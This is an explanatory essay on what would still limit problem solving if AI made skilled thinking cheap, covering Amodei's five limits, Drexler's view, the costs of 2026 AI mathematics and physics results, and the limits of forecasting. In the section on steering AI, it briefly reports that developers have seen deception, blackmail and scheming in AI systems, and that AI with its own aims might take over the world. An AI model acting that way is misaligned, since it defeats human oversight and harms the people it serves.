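# If intelligence became cheap: what would still limit problem solving, and who would choose the goals

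## What does it mean for intelligence to be cheap and abundant?

Intelligence is cheap and abundant when anyone who needs more skilled thinking can buy it for very little money and get it almost immediately. Such thinking, called cognitive labour, includes designing, proving, planning and analysing, whether people or AI do it. Until a few years ago, only people could do most of this work. A skilled engineer or biologist takes about twenty years to educate, needs sleep, and can work on only one hard problem at a time, so most of the problems such people might solve have to wait. If AI made their kind of thinking cheap, scientific and technical knowledge would no longer be scarce, and many problems would be solved. Others would remain unsolved for lack of experiments, energy, machines or agreement, and somebody would have to choose which goals to pursue with the new capability.

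### Keynes and DeepMind

The hope of ending scarcity predates the computer. In 1930, during a world depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that scarcity might be temporary. By his account, the ordinary person's standard of living had barely changed for some four thousand years before 1700, because important inventions were few and capital did not accumulate. Both conditions had since changed. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year becomes about seven times as large in a century, and technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 per cent a year. Keynes expected the standard of living in "progressive countries" to be between four and eight times as high by 2030. He concluded that, without major wars or large population growth, humanity might solve its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a hundred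 years.

Keynes's qualifications matter more here than his arithmetic. He separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them puts them above others. Abundance can satisfy hunger but not the wish to be ahead, because everyone else's standard rises too. He also named four things that would determine how quickly humanity escaped want: control of population, the avoidance of war and civil strife, a willingness to leave to science what properly belongs to it, and the margin between production and consumption. Only the last is economic in the narrow sense, and Keynes thought it would follow easily if people managed the other three. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom from want to live well.

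Keynes relied on investment and machinery, whereas the founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought, proposed to produce intelligence itself. McDowell (2026) reports a conversation in which Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, recalled the 2010 pitch to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He said the investors were confused. The second step makes the large assumption that everything else remains unsolved for lack of intelligence.

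### Bottlenecks and complements

That is true of some problems but not others, depending on the bottleneck, which is the input or step that limits the whole. Adding more of anything else helps little. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

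Suppose an air force has 100 planes, each of which needs one pilot, but only 60 pilots, so 40 planes sit idle. Each new pilot puts another plane in the air until there are 100 pilots. After that, another pilot adds nothing without another plane, so an extra plane, which would have been useless while others sat idle, becomes valuable. Planes and pilots are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. When one becomes plentiful, the other becomes scarce relative to need.

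Economists call the gain from one more unit of an input its marginal return. Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when a little more intelligence goes into it, and over what period. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, opens a 2026 paper on AI with Amodei's question. The answer depends on the task. A research project might take ten months, with six spent thinking and four waiting for cells to grow. If the thinking became instant, the project would still take four months. That is two and a half times as fast, but no further improvement in the AI could shorten it unless someone found a way to grow the cells faster or do without them. A mathematical proof that takes ten months of thought and no waiting has no such minimum time.

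### Powerful AI

Amodei's term for the technology he has in mind is powerful AI, and his definition has six parts:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing, so that it can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use: text, sound, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials or direct an experiment.
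- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification where it must, much as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or join together on one.

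Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". At 10 times human speed, a year of one researcher's thinking takes about five weeks, and at 100 times it takes under four days. A million copies at the lower speed would do the thinking of ten million people. Amodei repeated the definition unchanged in January 2026. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he judged that powerful AI was likely if the established trends in AI capability held for only another year or two.

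Powerful AI would not necessarily make intelligence cheap. A company or government that had it could keep it for its own use or charge a great deal for it. Intelligence would then be abundant for its owner but scarce or expensive for everyone else.

Amodei expected such a country of geniuses to speed up progress on many problems, but not to transform the world within days. Building hardware and running biological experiments take too long for that, and intelligence, he wrote, "isn't magic fairy dust". He found it just as implausible that real-world data and social habits already limit progress so much that better thinking would add very little. He could think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very able people would help solve faster, particularly if they could act on the world as well as analyse it.

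### The five limits

Amodei took a position between those extremes and named five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on his essay, shows how these factors limit progress more in some fields than in others.

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Planning an experiment or a building faster doesn't speed up the cells, the animals or the construction work. A system that runs at a hundred times human speed could do a hundred days' worth of human thinking in the day it waits for a result.

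Missing data is a separate obstacle. When two theories fit every existing observation, no amount of reasoning can show which is right, so someone has to measure something new.

Some systems are intrinsically complex and hard to predict even with good data. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements about a thousand times as accurate. A more intelligent forecaster would do little better with the same measurements.

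Constraints from people include laws, clinical trial rules, the conduct of governments and ordinary people's reluctance to change their habits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei granted that many social structures are inefficient or even harmful, but held that an AI with good aims would not break laws or harm people to get around them. This limit therefore holds partly because a well-behaved system would accept it. Some readers thought he understated the limit, including the economist Tyler Cowen. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Cowen quoted the passage on planes and pilots with approval, but considered human failings and legal and institutional constraints more binding than Amodei did, and so expected slower progress. Amodei has since moved some way towards Cowen's view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he feared that new products would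 overwhelm agencies designed for a slower pace of invention.

Physical laws set the only permanent limits, but technology can be far from reaching them. Erasing one bit of information, for example, requires a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit. In a LessWrong forum discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter estimated that a common AI chip uses about ten million times that minimum.

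Four of these five limits come from nature. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) starts from almost the same premise, that AI does nearly every computer-based scientific task better, faster and more cheaply than people, but lists rather different limits: selection (choosing what to pursue), physical evidence, validation, trust, and institutions with the authority to make decisions and answer for them. Physical evidence covers much of what Amodei meant by slow experiments and missing data. The other four concern what people choose, believe and authorise, which Amodei grouped under one heading.

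### The short run and the long run

Amodei argued that these limits hold intelligence back heavily at first, but that over time it "increasingly routes around the other factors", though they never disappear. In biology, for example, better cell models or simulations could predict what a drug will do in a human body, so fewer slow trials would be needed. New instruments and techniques can also supply missing data and help researchers understand systems that were too complex for their predecessors.

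He applied the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thought this would probably happen but would matter less than people imagine, because an even smarter system would still be limited by the same experiments and institutions.

Several commenters on LessWrong disagreed. One asked how anyone could be confident that a given bottleneck has no way round it, when AI could put more intellectual work into the problem than civilisation has so far put into any subject. Another suggested that humanlike robots alone could speed up experiments by a factor of ten or more. These are fair objections to treating any particular limit as permanent, but they are weaker evidence about how soon it could be overcome, because someone would first have to build and test the robots while building and testing are still slow.

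*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a simple model to estimate that a thousandfold increase in research effort from AI would yield more than a century of technological progress in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises the required increase to ten-thousandfold, and still judges a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. The extra factor of ten is an assumption, and it treats more thinking as able to compensate for these bottlenecks. That is reasonable where better analysis lets researchers run fewer experiments. But where thinking and experiments are strict complements, like pilots and planes, no amount of one makes up for a lack of the other. The disagreement is therefore about how many real tasks have this strict requirement, and for how long.

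### Intelligence as a resource

The phrase "a country of geniuses" suggests a population whose members might have plans of their own. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, prefers to think of intelligence as a resource, more like an electricity supply than a nation. He set out this view in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), which draws together two years of essays from his series *AI Prospects*. People call a child intelligent for what it can learn, he observed, and an adult for what he or she can do. Humans have both abilities together, but AI developers separate them by training a model, then freezing it and putting it to work. The frozen model performs tasks without changing itself. Developers also combine many models into larger systems and copy them into thousands of different roles. On this view, what people should do with AI is a more central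 question than what "it" will do with people.

In Drexler's scheme, abundant intelligence provides implementation capacity, the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. He expected AI to speed up every stage. Models generate alternative designs, faster feedback shortens development, automation expands production, systems that people can talk to are easier to introduce, and constant monitoring shows what needs changing. Those changes inform the next round of design, and some of the new capacity is used to build more capacity.

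Drexler was also more hopeful than Amodei about obstacles, and thought AI would often overcome them. Its users could split a large job into parts that suit AI, replace a whole process when repairing one step would not help, or bypass an organisation that refuses to adapt. These methods mostly address bad organisation, which is common. They help less with biological delays, such as a cell culture that needs three weeks to grow.

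Acting on knowledge also requires implementation capacity. A country may have the complete recipe for a vaccine and still lack the factory, the refrigerated lorries, the nurses, or a public willing to take the injection. Drexler gives an example from his own field, the proposed manufacture of goods with every atom in its intended place. By his account, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found the physical principles sound in 2006 and called for a research programme, but the report was then forgotten. Drexler advocates the technology, so his summary is not neutral, but even in his version no factory has been built in the two decades since. Cheap intelligence would help with much of the work of turning a principle into a product, because laying out a factory and planning a delivery route are also cognitive labour, but physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set would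 remain.

### The assumption that people can steer AI

Asking which problems people would solve with cheap intelligence assumes that the AI does what they ask and stays open to correction. Drexler thinks this is achievable. Evolution shaped every earlier intelligence for survival, whereas developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, so he sees no reason why high capability must bring a drive for self-preservation. He accepts that a system that persistently pursued unlimited goals would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but he regards such goals as the result of design choices. Amodei is more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that developers have already seen deception, blackmail and scheming in their systems. He rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable but treats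 loss of control as a real risk.

Steerability is therefore an assumption here, not a forecast. Drexler calls this method conditional analysis. It assumes that a good outcome is possible and works backwards to what that outcome would require. Its conclusions take the form "if people can steer AI and skilled thinking becomes cheap, then experiments, energy or agreement will limit how fast problems are solved". A reader can test this reasoning without deciding how likely the condition is.

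If people can no longer steer AI, they no longer choose the goals. Amodei judges that an AI "country" with its own aims would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world. Every bottleneck that slows the use of intelligence would then also slow a takeover, and people would have to regain control before they could choose which problems to solve.

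## How cheap has new knowledge already become?

In late 2026, AI can produce some kinds of new knowledge for a few dollars. The clearest cases come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where a result is a proof or a calculation and requires no laboratory. Other fields have changed much less. Even in mathematics, most of the cost of a result comes from things other than the successful attempt.

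### Mathematics

Five years ago, OpenAI researchers tested a model on school word problems. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, the model scored 55 per cent, slightly less than a group of children aged nine to 12, and the researchers were delighted.

Models now solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the big news in mid-2025 was still OpenAI and Google DeepMind winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems.

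One of the first big results concerned a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Among n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found grids that do slightly better and conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For some fixed power above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more pairs than n raised to that power. Nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) then published a shorter version of the proof that they had verified themselves. They traced its crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier human work.

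The Jacobian conjecture fell in July. It concerns polynomial maps, which move each point to a new position using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and is not zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) traces the problem to 1884. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with the company's Claude Fable model and posted it online. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

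- u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse and the conjecture is false. A reader can check this by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it by computer on the day of the announcement.

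Both results are counterexamples, which might suggest that AI is mostly good at searching for exceptions. Later results suggest otherwise.

In October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, introducing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company counts 63 per cent of these problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the 372 results, about a fifth, are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days, and fewer than half came with a version that a computer could check.

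In one of the October papers, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. The hypothesis says that the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(1/2). The model proved a limit of roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, leaving out smaller factors, the hypothesis allows an error of 10¹² and the model's result allows 10²¹. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis on 20 November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035.

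### Theoretical physics

The physics results are less spectacular, but they reveal more about ordinary research. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest unpublished problems they could supply with answers that were easy to verify and hard to guess. They collected 50, ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Most call for "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends an existing result with known techniques. A supervisor might give such a problem to a new graduate student.

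One problem is to calculate the Page time of a model black hole, roughly when information starts to come out in its radiation. A physicist has to find a paper that treats a similar case in five dimensions, rework its equations for four, and write a program to solve them. One of that paper's authors took about a day. The team estimated that before current AI systems existed, other experts would have needed several days, and only a few could have done it at all.

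The team gave five AI agents one attempt at each problem, with no hints. Each agent was a model with software that let it use tools such as web search and a programming environment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. Without web access, it solved 46. The team initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found that those answers were right and the experts' solutions contained errors.

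The exact score is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a single run. Some contributors had also used AI to work out their solutions, so the team could not rule out that the models had already been exposed to some of the material. Neither problem is large enough to account for a score of 49 out of 50. The more important limit is that the questions had definite answers. A physicist reaches that kind of calculation only late in a project, after choosing a theory, asking an interesting question about it and turning that question into a solvable problem. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

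Longer pieces of work cost more. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. Astra at its highest setting cost an average of $26.91 per run, more than ten times its average in *TheoPhysEval*. Half of its runs cost $15.24 or less, but the most expensive 5% cost over $90 each.

### Three different prices

When people say AI has become cheap, they may be referring to any of three amounts. The price of a fixed level of ability is what a buyer pays for work of a given standard, whichever model does it. The price of the best model is what a buyer pays for work of the highest standard available. The cost of a finished result is everything people spend to get one result that holds up, including failed attempts and their own time.

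Comparing models that do equally well gives the price of a fixed level of ability. Without web access, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 of the 50 physics problems. Astra's run cost $95 and Opus's cost $275, so in the same season one buyer could have paid almost three times as much as another for the same score. The results with web access show how misleading other measures of price can be:

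| Agent | Solved, of 50 | Cost of the run | Cost per solved problem | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 | 37 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 | 211 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 | 607 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | $37 | $1.39 | 1,026 million |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $312 | $14.84 | 972 million |

Companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. DeepSeek's tokens worked out about 85 times cheaper than Astra's, but DeepSeek used 27 times as many and solved fewer problems, so its cost per solved problem was only about 40 per cent lower. Buyers may also pay less than the list price. The team paid $180 for a subscription to run GLM on both sets of tests, instead of $683 at the usual rates.

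The price of a fixed level of ability appears to be falling. In *FrontierPhysics*, an average run cost $10.35 with GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, $6.38 with GPT-6 Sol and $5.33 with GPT-6.1 Sol. If each version is at least as able as the one before, the price of work of the same quality roughly halved over these releases. The comparison is loose because the runs may not have used the same effort setting.

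The price of the best model need not fall as older capabilities get cheaper. Each time a cheaper model matches last year's best, a developer can offer something better at a higher price. In *FrontierPhysics*, a run with the cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost 41 cents, while a run with Astra at its highest setting cost about 66 times as much. Whether the better model is worth the extra money depends partly on whether a cheaper one can solve the problem. Astra solved 22 physics problems that DeepSeek got wrong.

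For the hardest problems, the best model may not be for sale. In September, OpenAI used an unreleased model to prove that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of $6 million to $10 million. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent, at roughly $7 to $11 an hour. According to OpenAI's account in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the company spent so heavily only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one of the prize problems.

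Few universities could afford that. Theoretical physics has traditionally needed little money, which helped researchers at poorer institutions compete. Chandra and colleagues worry that harder problems will change this. Computing power is also limited at any moment. If buyers want more than the data centres can supply, sellers can keep prices high even when each answer takes less computing.

### Paying for the failures

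Nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed, so a buyer has to pay for the failures too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this cost in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered important and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its answer in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof.

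A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other four models solved none. But Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, more than 40 times the cost of either successful attempt. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more problems. That brought the total to five solutions for over $220,000, or about $44,000 each.

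Repeating a success cost much less. Astra solved one of its first two problems in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271 each. Most of the money therefore went on finding out which problems the model could solve. Lean also added to the cost, because it requires every step in full detail. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

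Leech and colleagues put the computing for each result in OpenAI's October release at very roughly $100 to $1,000, based on OpenAI's average of about three hours on its ChatGPT Pro service. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company set its agents 4,000 problems and has not released data on the failures. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the average cost of the 372 results was between $1,100 and $11,000. Counting only the problems that OpenAI regards as fully solved raises this to between $1,700 and $17,000. Epoch AI's $10,000 falls within both ranges, although Epoch tested different problems under different rules.

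Published prices often leave out failed attempts and human work. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematics problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten. Willison (2026) took the same figure as the price of each solution, which would make the total about $20,000. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The figure also excludes the work of the people who turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help.

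### A solved calculation and a day's pay

Suppose a theoretical physicist costs an employer $150,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, and works 220 days, or about $680 a day. A typical problem in *TheoPhysEval* takes a world expert about a day or less, and Astra charges $2.33 to attempt it. On those figures, the AI is about 290 times cheaper. It would still be almost 100 times cheaper than a day's work by a junior researcher who costs $50,000 a year and would probably need longer than a day.

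But people had already done part of the work in the test. Experts chose the problems, and the team rewrote them so that each had a single numerical answer to compare with a known solution. A physicist doing new research has no known solution to check against. Suppose she spends one hour of an eight-hour day stating the problem precisely and checking the answer. Her hour costs $85, so the calculation costs about $87 in all, and the saving falls from a factor of 290 to about eight. If she needs half a day, it falls to about two.

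In the one-hour case, AI accounts for less than 3 per cent of the bill. Making it free would save $2.33, while halving the physicist's hour would save more than $42. Her time complements the AI's calculation and now makes up most of the cost.

At the same daily rate, Epoch AI's $10,000 per solution to an Erdős problem would pay for about 15 days of an expert's time, and its $44,000 for about 65 days. Bloom had chosen problems that he thought significant and difficult, and mathematicians had not solved them in much longer than that. The solutions were cheap even with every failure included, but a buyer could not have chosen which five problems would be solved.

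### What the cheap results have in common

In each of these cases, someone could check the answer without waiting for an experiment. Mint gives this as one reason AI improved so quickly at mathematics, where answers are right or wrong and a model can therefore learn from its mistakes. Checkable answers also help after training. OpenAI could give its agents 4,000 problems, discard the nine in ten they failed to solve, and publish the rest. A company could not do this with 4,000 candidate drugs that it had to test in patients.

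Theoretical computer science, which is also purely deductive, has the same advantage, as does some work on computer security. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for weaknesses in cryptography and found some. An expert can confirm such a weakness by following the mathematics or carrying out the attack.

AI also lets amateurs contribute. In late November an engineering student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where people lend their ordinary AI subscriptions to work on open mathematical problems. Within days the site reported 2,616 solutions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many are minor questions about sequences of whole numbers, and some agents proved the wrong statement because someone had mistranslated the problem into Lean. The count is therefore a poor measure of mathematical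 progress, but it is better evidence that amateurs can take part, since each participant needed only a subscription and a problem to work on.

Less has changed where researchers can't check an answer this way. Chandra and colleagues report that current agents are poor at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one that is still interesting. When asked for new problems, agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find dull. The team acknowledges that these are impressions from experience and conversation, not measurements.

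Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. At Astra's average token price in *TheoPhysEval*, that many tokens would cost only about $1,200, so the failure is weak evidence of what an effort as large as the one on Navier–Stokes might achieve. The essay's better argument for doubt is that physicists rely on experiments to decide between theories that all work on paper. On that view, AI has changed the purely deductive fields most, and the more a science depends on observation, the less AI will change it. The mathematics and physics results of 2026 fit that pattern, though the pattern is one writer's interpretation and not the result of a survey of the sciences.

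## Which problems does more thinking not solve?

AI has made new knowledge easiest to gain where reasoning alone can settle a question. For other questions, more reasoning may add almost nothing. There may be too little data to choose between theories, the system may be chaotic, the event may be random, or the computation may be too large to finish. Some writers go further and argue that intelligence has diminishing returns, so a mind far above the human level would often do little better than a clever person.

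### A bound on intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, argued in a series of posts in March 2026 that intelligence has an upper limit. Noah Smith, who writes about economics, quoted the posts in July on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet sees intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, and thinks people are wrong to picture it as something like height, which can always increase. Smith takes the ratio to mean how much a reasoner can extract from the data it has. Chollet compares getting closer to the limit to "making the ball rounder", and at some point the ball is so round that further work hardly matters. He accepted that people are not quite at the limit and that machines also have speed and perfect recall, but he thought people could get most of those benefits from tools.

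Few people would dispute that there is a limit to how much intelligence can help. A perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, and a genius can do no better. How close people already are to the limit matters more, and it depends on the task. They are not close in chess, where Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), puts the best programs' lead over the best people at about 2.4 pawns. The mathematics results of 2026, most of which came after Chollet's posts, show that people were not close in mathematics either. But Smith suspects that no mind could be much better than people are at choosing a restaurant, because the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he discusses mathematics but merely sensible when he discusses where to eat.

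Even where people are near Chollet's bound on the quality of each judgement, AI could add a great deal by increasing the number of judgements, which the bound does not limit. A thousand agents, each no wiser than one good engineer, can examine a thousand designs in the time she takes to examine one. A company can also add agents by building another data centre, which is much faster than raising another generation of engineers.

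### Too little data

The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave an early version of the argument that thinking can't replace data in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). He was answering people who expected a smarter-than-human AI to solve the remaining problems of science within days, a belief in thinking alone that he called "thinkism". He argued that nobody could work out how a cell ages just by thinking about the existing literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new without a collider.

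Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the odds between two theories after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the observation is under one theory than under the other. Suppose a physicist considers two theories equally likely, and both give the same probability to everything anyone has measured. The multiplier is 1, so the odds stay even however long she thinks. If an experiment then produced a result that the first theory made 90 per cent likely and the second 10 per cent, the odds would move to nine to one in favour of the first.

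Existing data can have consequences that nobody has worked out, so Kelly went too far in saying "nothing new". The scenario he was mocking began with an AI that solved protein folding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) notes that AI has since vastly surpassed people at that task. AI did so by learning from structures that laboratories had already measured.

Good thinking also reduces the number of new measurements needed. Suppose 1,000 theories fit the evidence and each experiment gives a yes-or-no result. Testing the theories one at a time could take 999 experiments. A scientist who can always find an experiment that splits the remaining theories in half needs only ten. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't guarantee finding the right theory with nine, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible combinations.

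Other data are missing only because nobody has recorded them. Smith's example in Asia Times is Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that nobody could write down how Zeiss does this, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. Sensors and smart glasses could record tricks like these in a factory, and AI could search the recordings for improvements to try, which would take speed and memory more than deep insight.

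### Chaos

Better data help much less in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. Call the error in today's measurement ε and the growth rate λ, so that after a time t the error is εe^(λt). If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

T = ln(Δ/ε) / λ

Making the measurement a thousand times more accurate divides ε by 1,000 and extends the forecast by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. In the earlier weather example, errors double every day, so λ is about 0.69 per day and the forecast extends by about ten days. A measurement a million times more accurate extends it by about twenty days, and each further ten days requires another thousandfold improvement in accuracy.

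Better thinking can correct mistakes in the model and may well help design better instruments. But it can't change λ, which is a property of the system, and because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, even a very large improvement in an instrument extends the forecast only modestly.

Real weather is harder to predict than the formula implies. Small swirls of air change faster than large storms, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement gained five days, the second two and a half, and each later one half as much as the one before it, the total gain would never exceed ten days. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts random about 15 days ahead.

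However, some systems may only look chaotic. Smith points out that researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of human conversation without much success, yet language models now converse fluently. He uses "cloud laws" to mean regularities that are too diffuse for a person to grasp but that a machine can exploit, and he suggests that economies, turbulent air or hot plasma might obey them too. This is a guess based on one success, in a field with an enormous supply of text to learn from. If Smith is right, AI could greatly improve forecasts in fields where today's models are poor, but the same λ would still limit its forecasts of systems that really are chaotic.

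### Chance

Some events are random. As far as physicists know, nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom decays, so no reasoner can predict it. Nobody can observe everything that influences elections and wars, so they are also partly unpredictable, though not random in the same sense. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the mistakes that remain however well a forecaster reasons "irreducible error."

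In a simple case anyone can calculate this error. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster gives q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

For an event with a 70 per cent chance, the first part is 0.21 whatever the forecaster does. A forecast of 60 per cent adds 0.01. A perfect reasoner with the same information could remove only that 0.01, as we would expect from Chollet's round ball analogy.

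New information can reduce the first part. Suppose the 70 per cent is an average of two situations, with a true chance of 95 per cent in two-thirds of cases and 20 per cent in the rest. A forecaster who sees a private poll revealing which situation applies can average 0.085 instead of 0.21. Except for events like atomic decay, then, how much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can find out.

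### AI against expert forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already near the limit in forecasting world events. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting elections, for example, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as giving an 80 per cent chance to things that happen 70 per cent of the time.

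The forecasting platform Metaculus has run the closest thing to a direct test. For its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters with excellent records ("Pros") answered 99 questions on subjects such as petrol prices and company filings. AI bots answered the same questions and 198 others without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the 198 other questions, then combined the forecasts of each team into one. When an event happens, the bot team scores 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability). Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

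*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for all six seasons in which Pros took part. The last column below shows each score as the probability the bots would have given to an event that the Pros considered 60 per cent likely and that then happened.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
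| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The Pros had a statistically clear lead over the bots in three of the first four seasons, but not since. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 per cent of the time. But the tournaments are too small to detect a slight advantage. The spring results were compatible with anything from a human lead of almost five points to a bot lead of more than two. Individual Pros also did better than the team scores suggest. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

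ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI with superforecasters, people whose predictions have been exceptionally accurate. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI with how superforecasters performed at a single point in time. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human predictions for autumn 2026.

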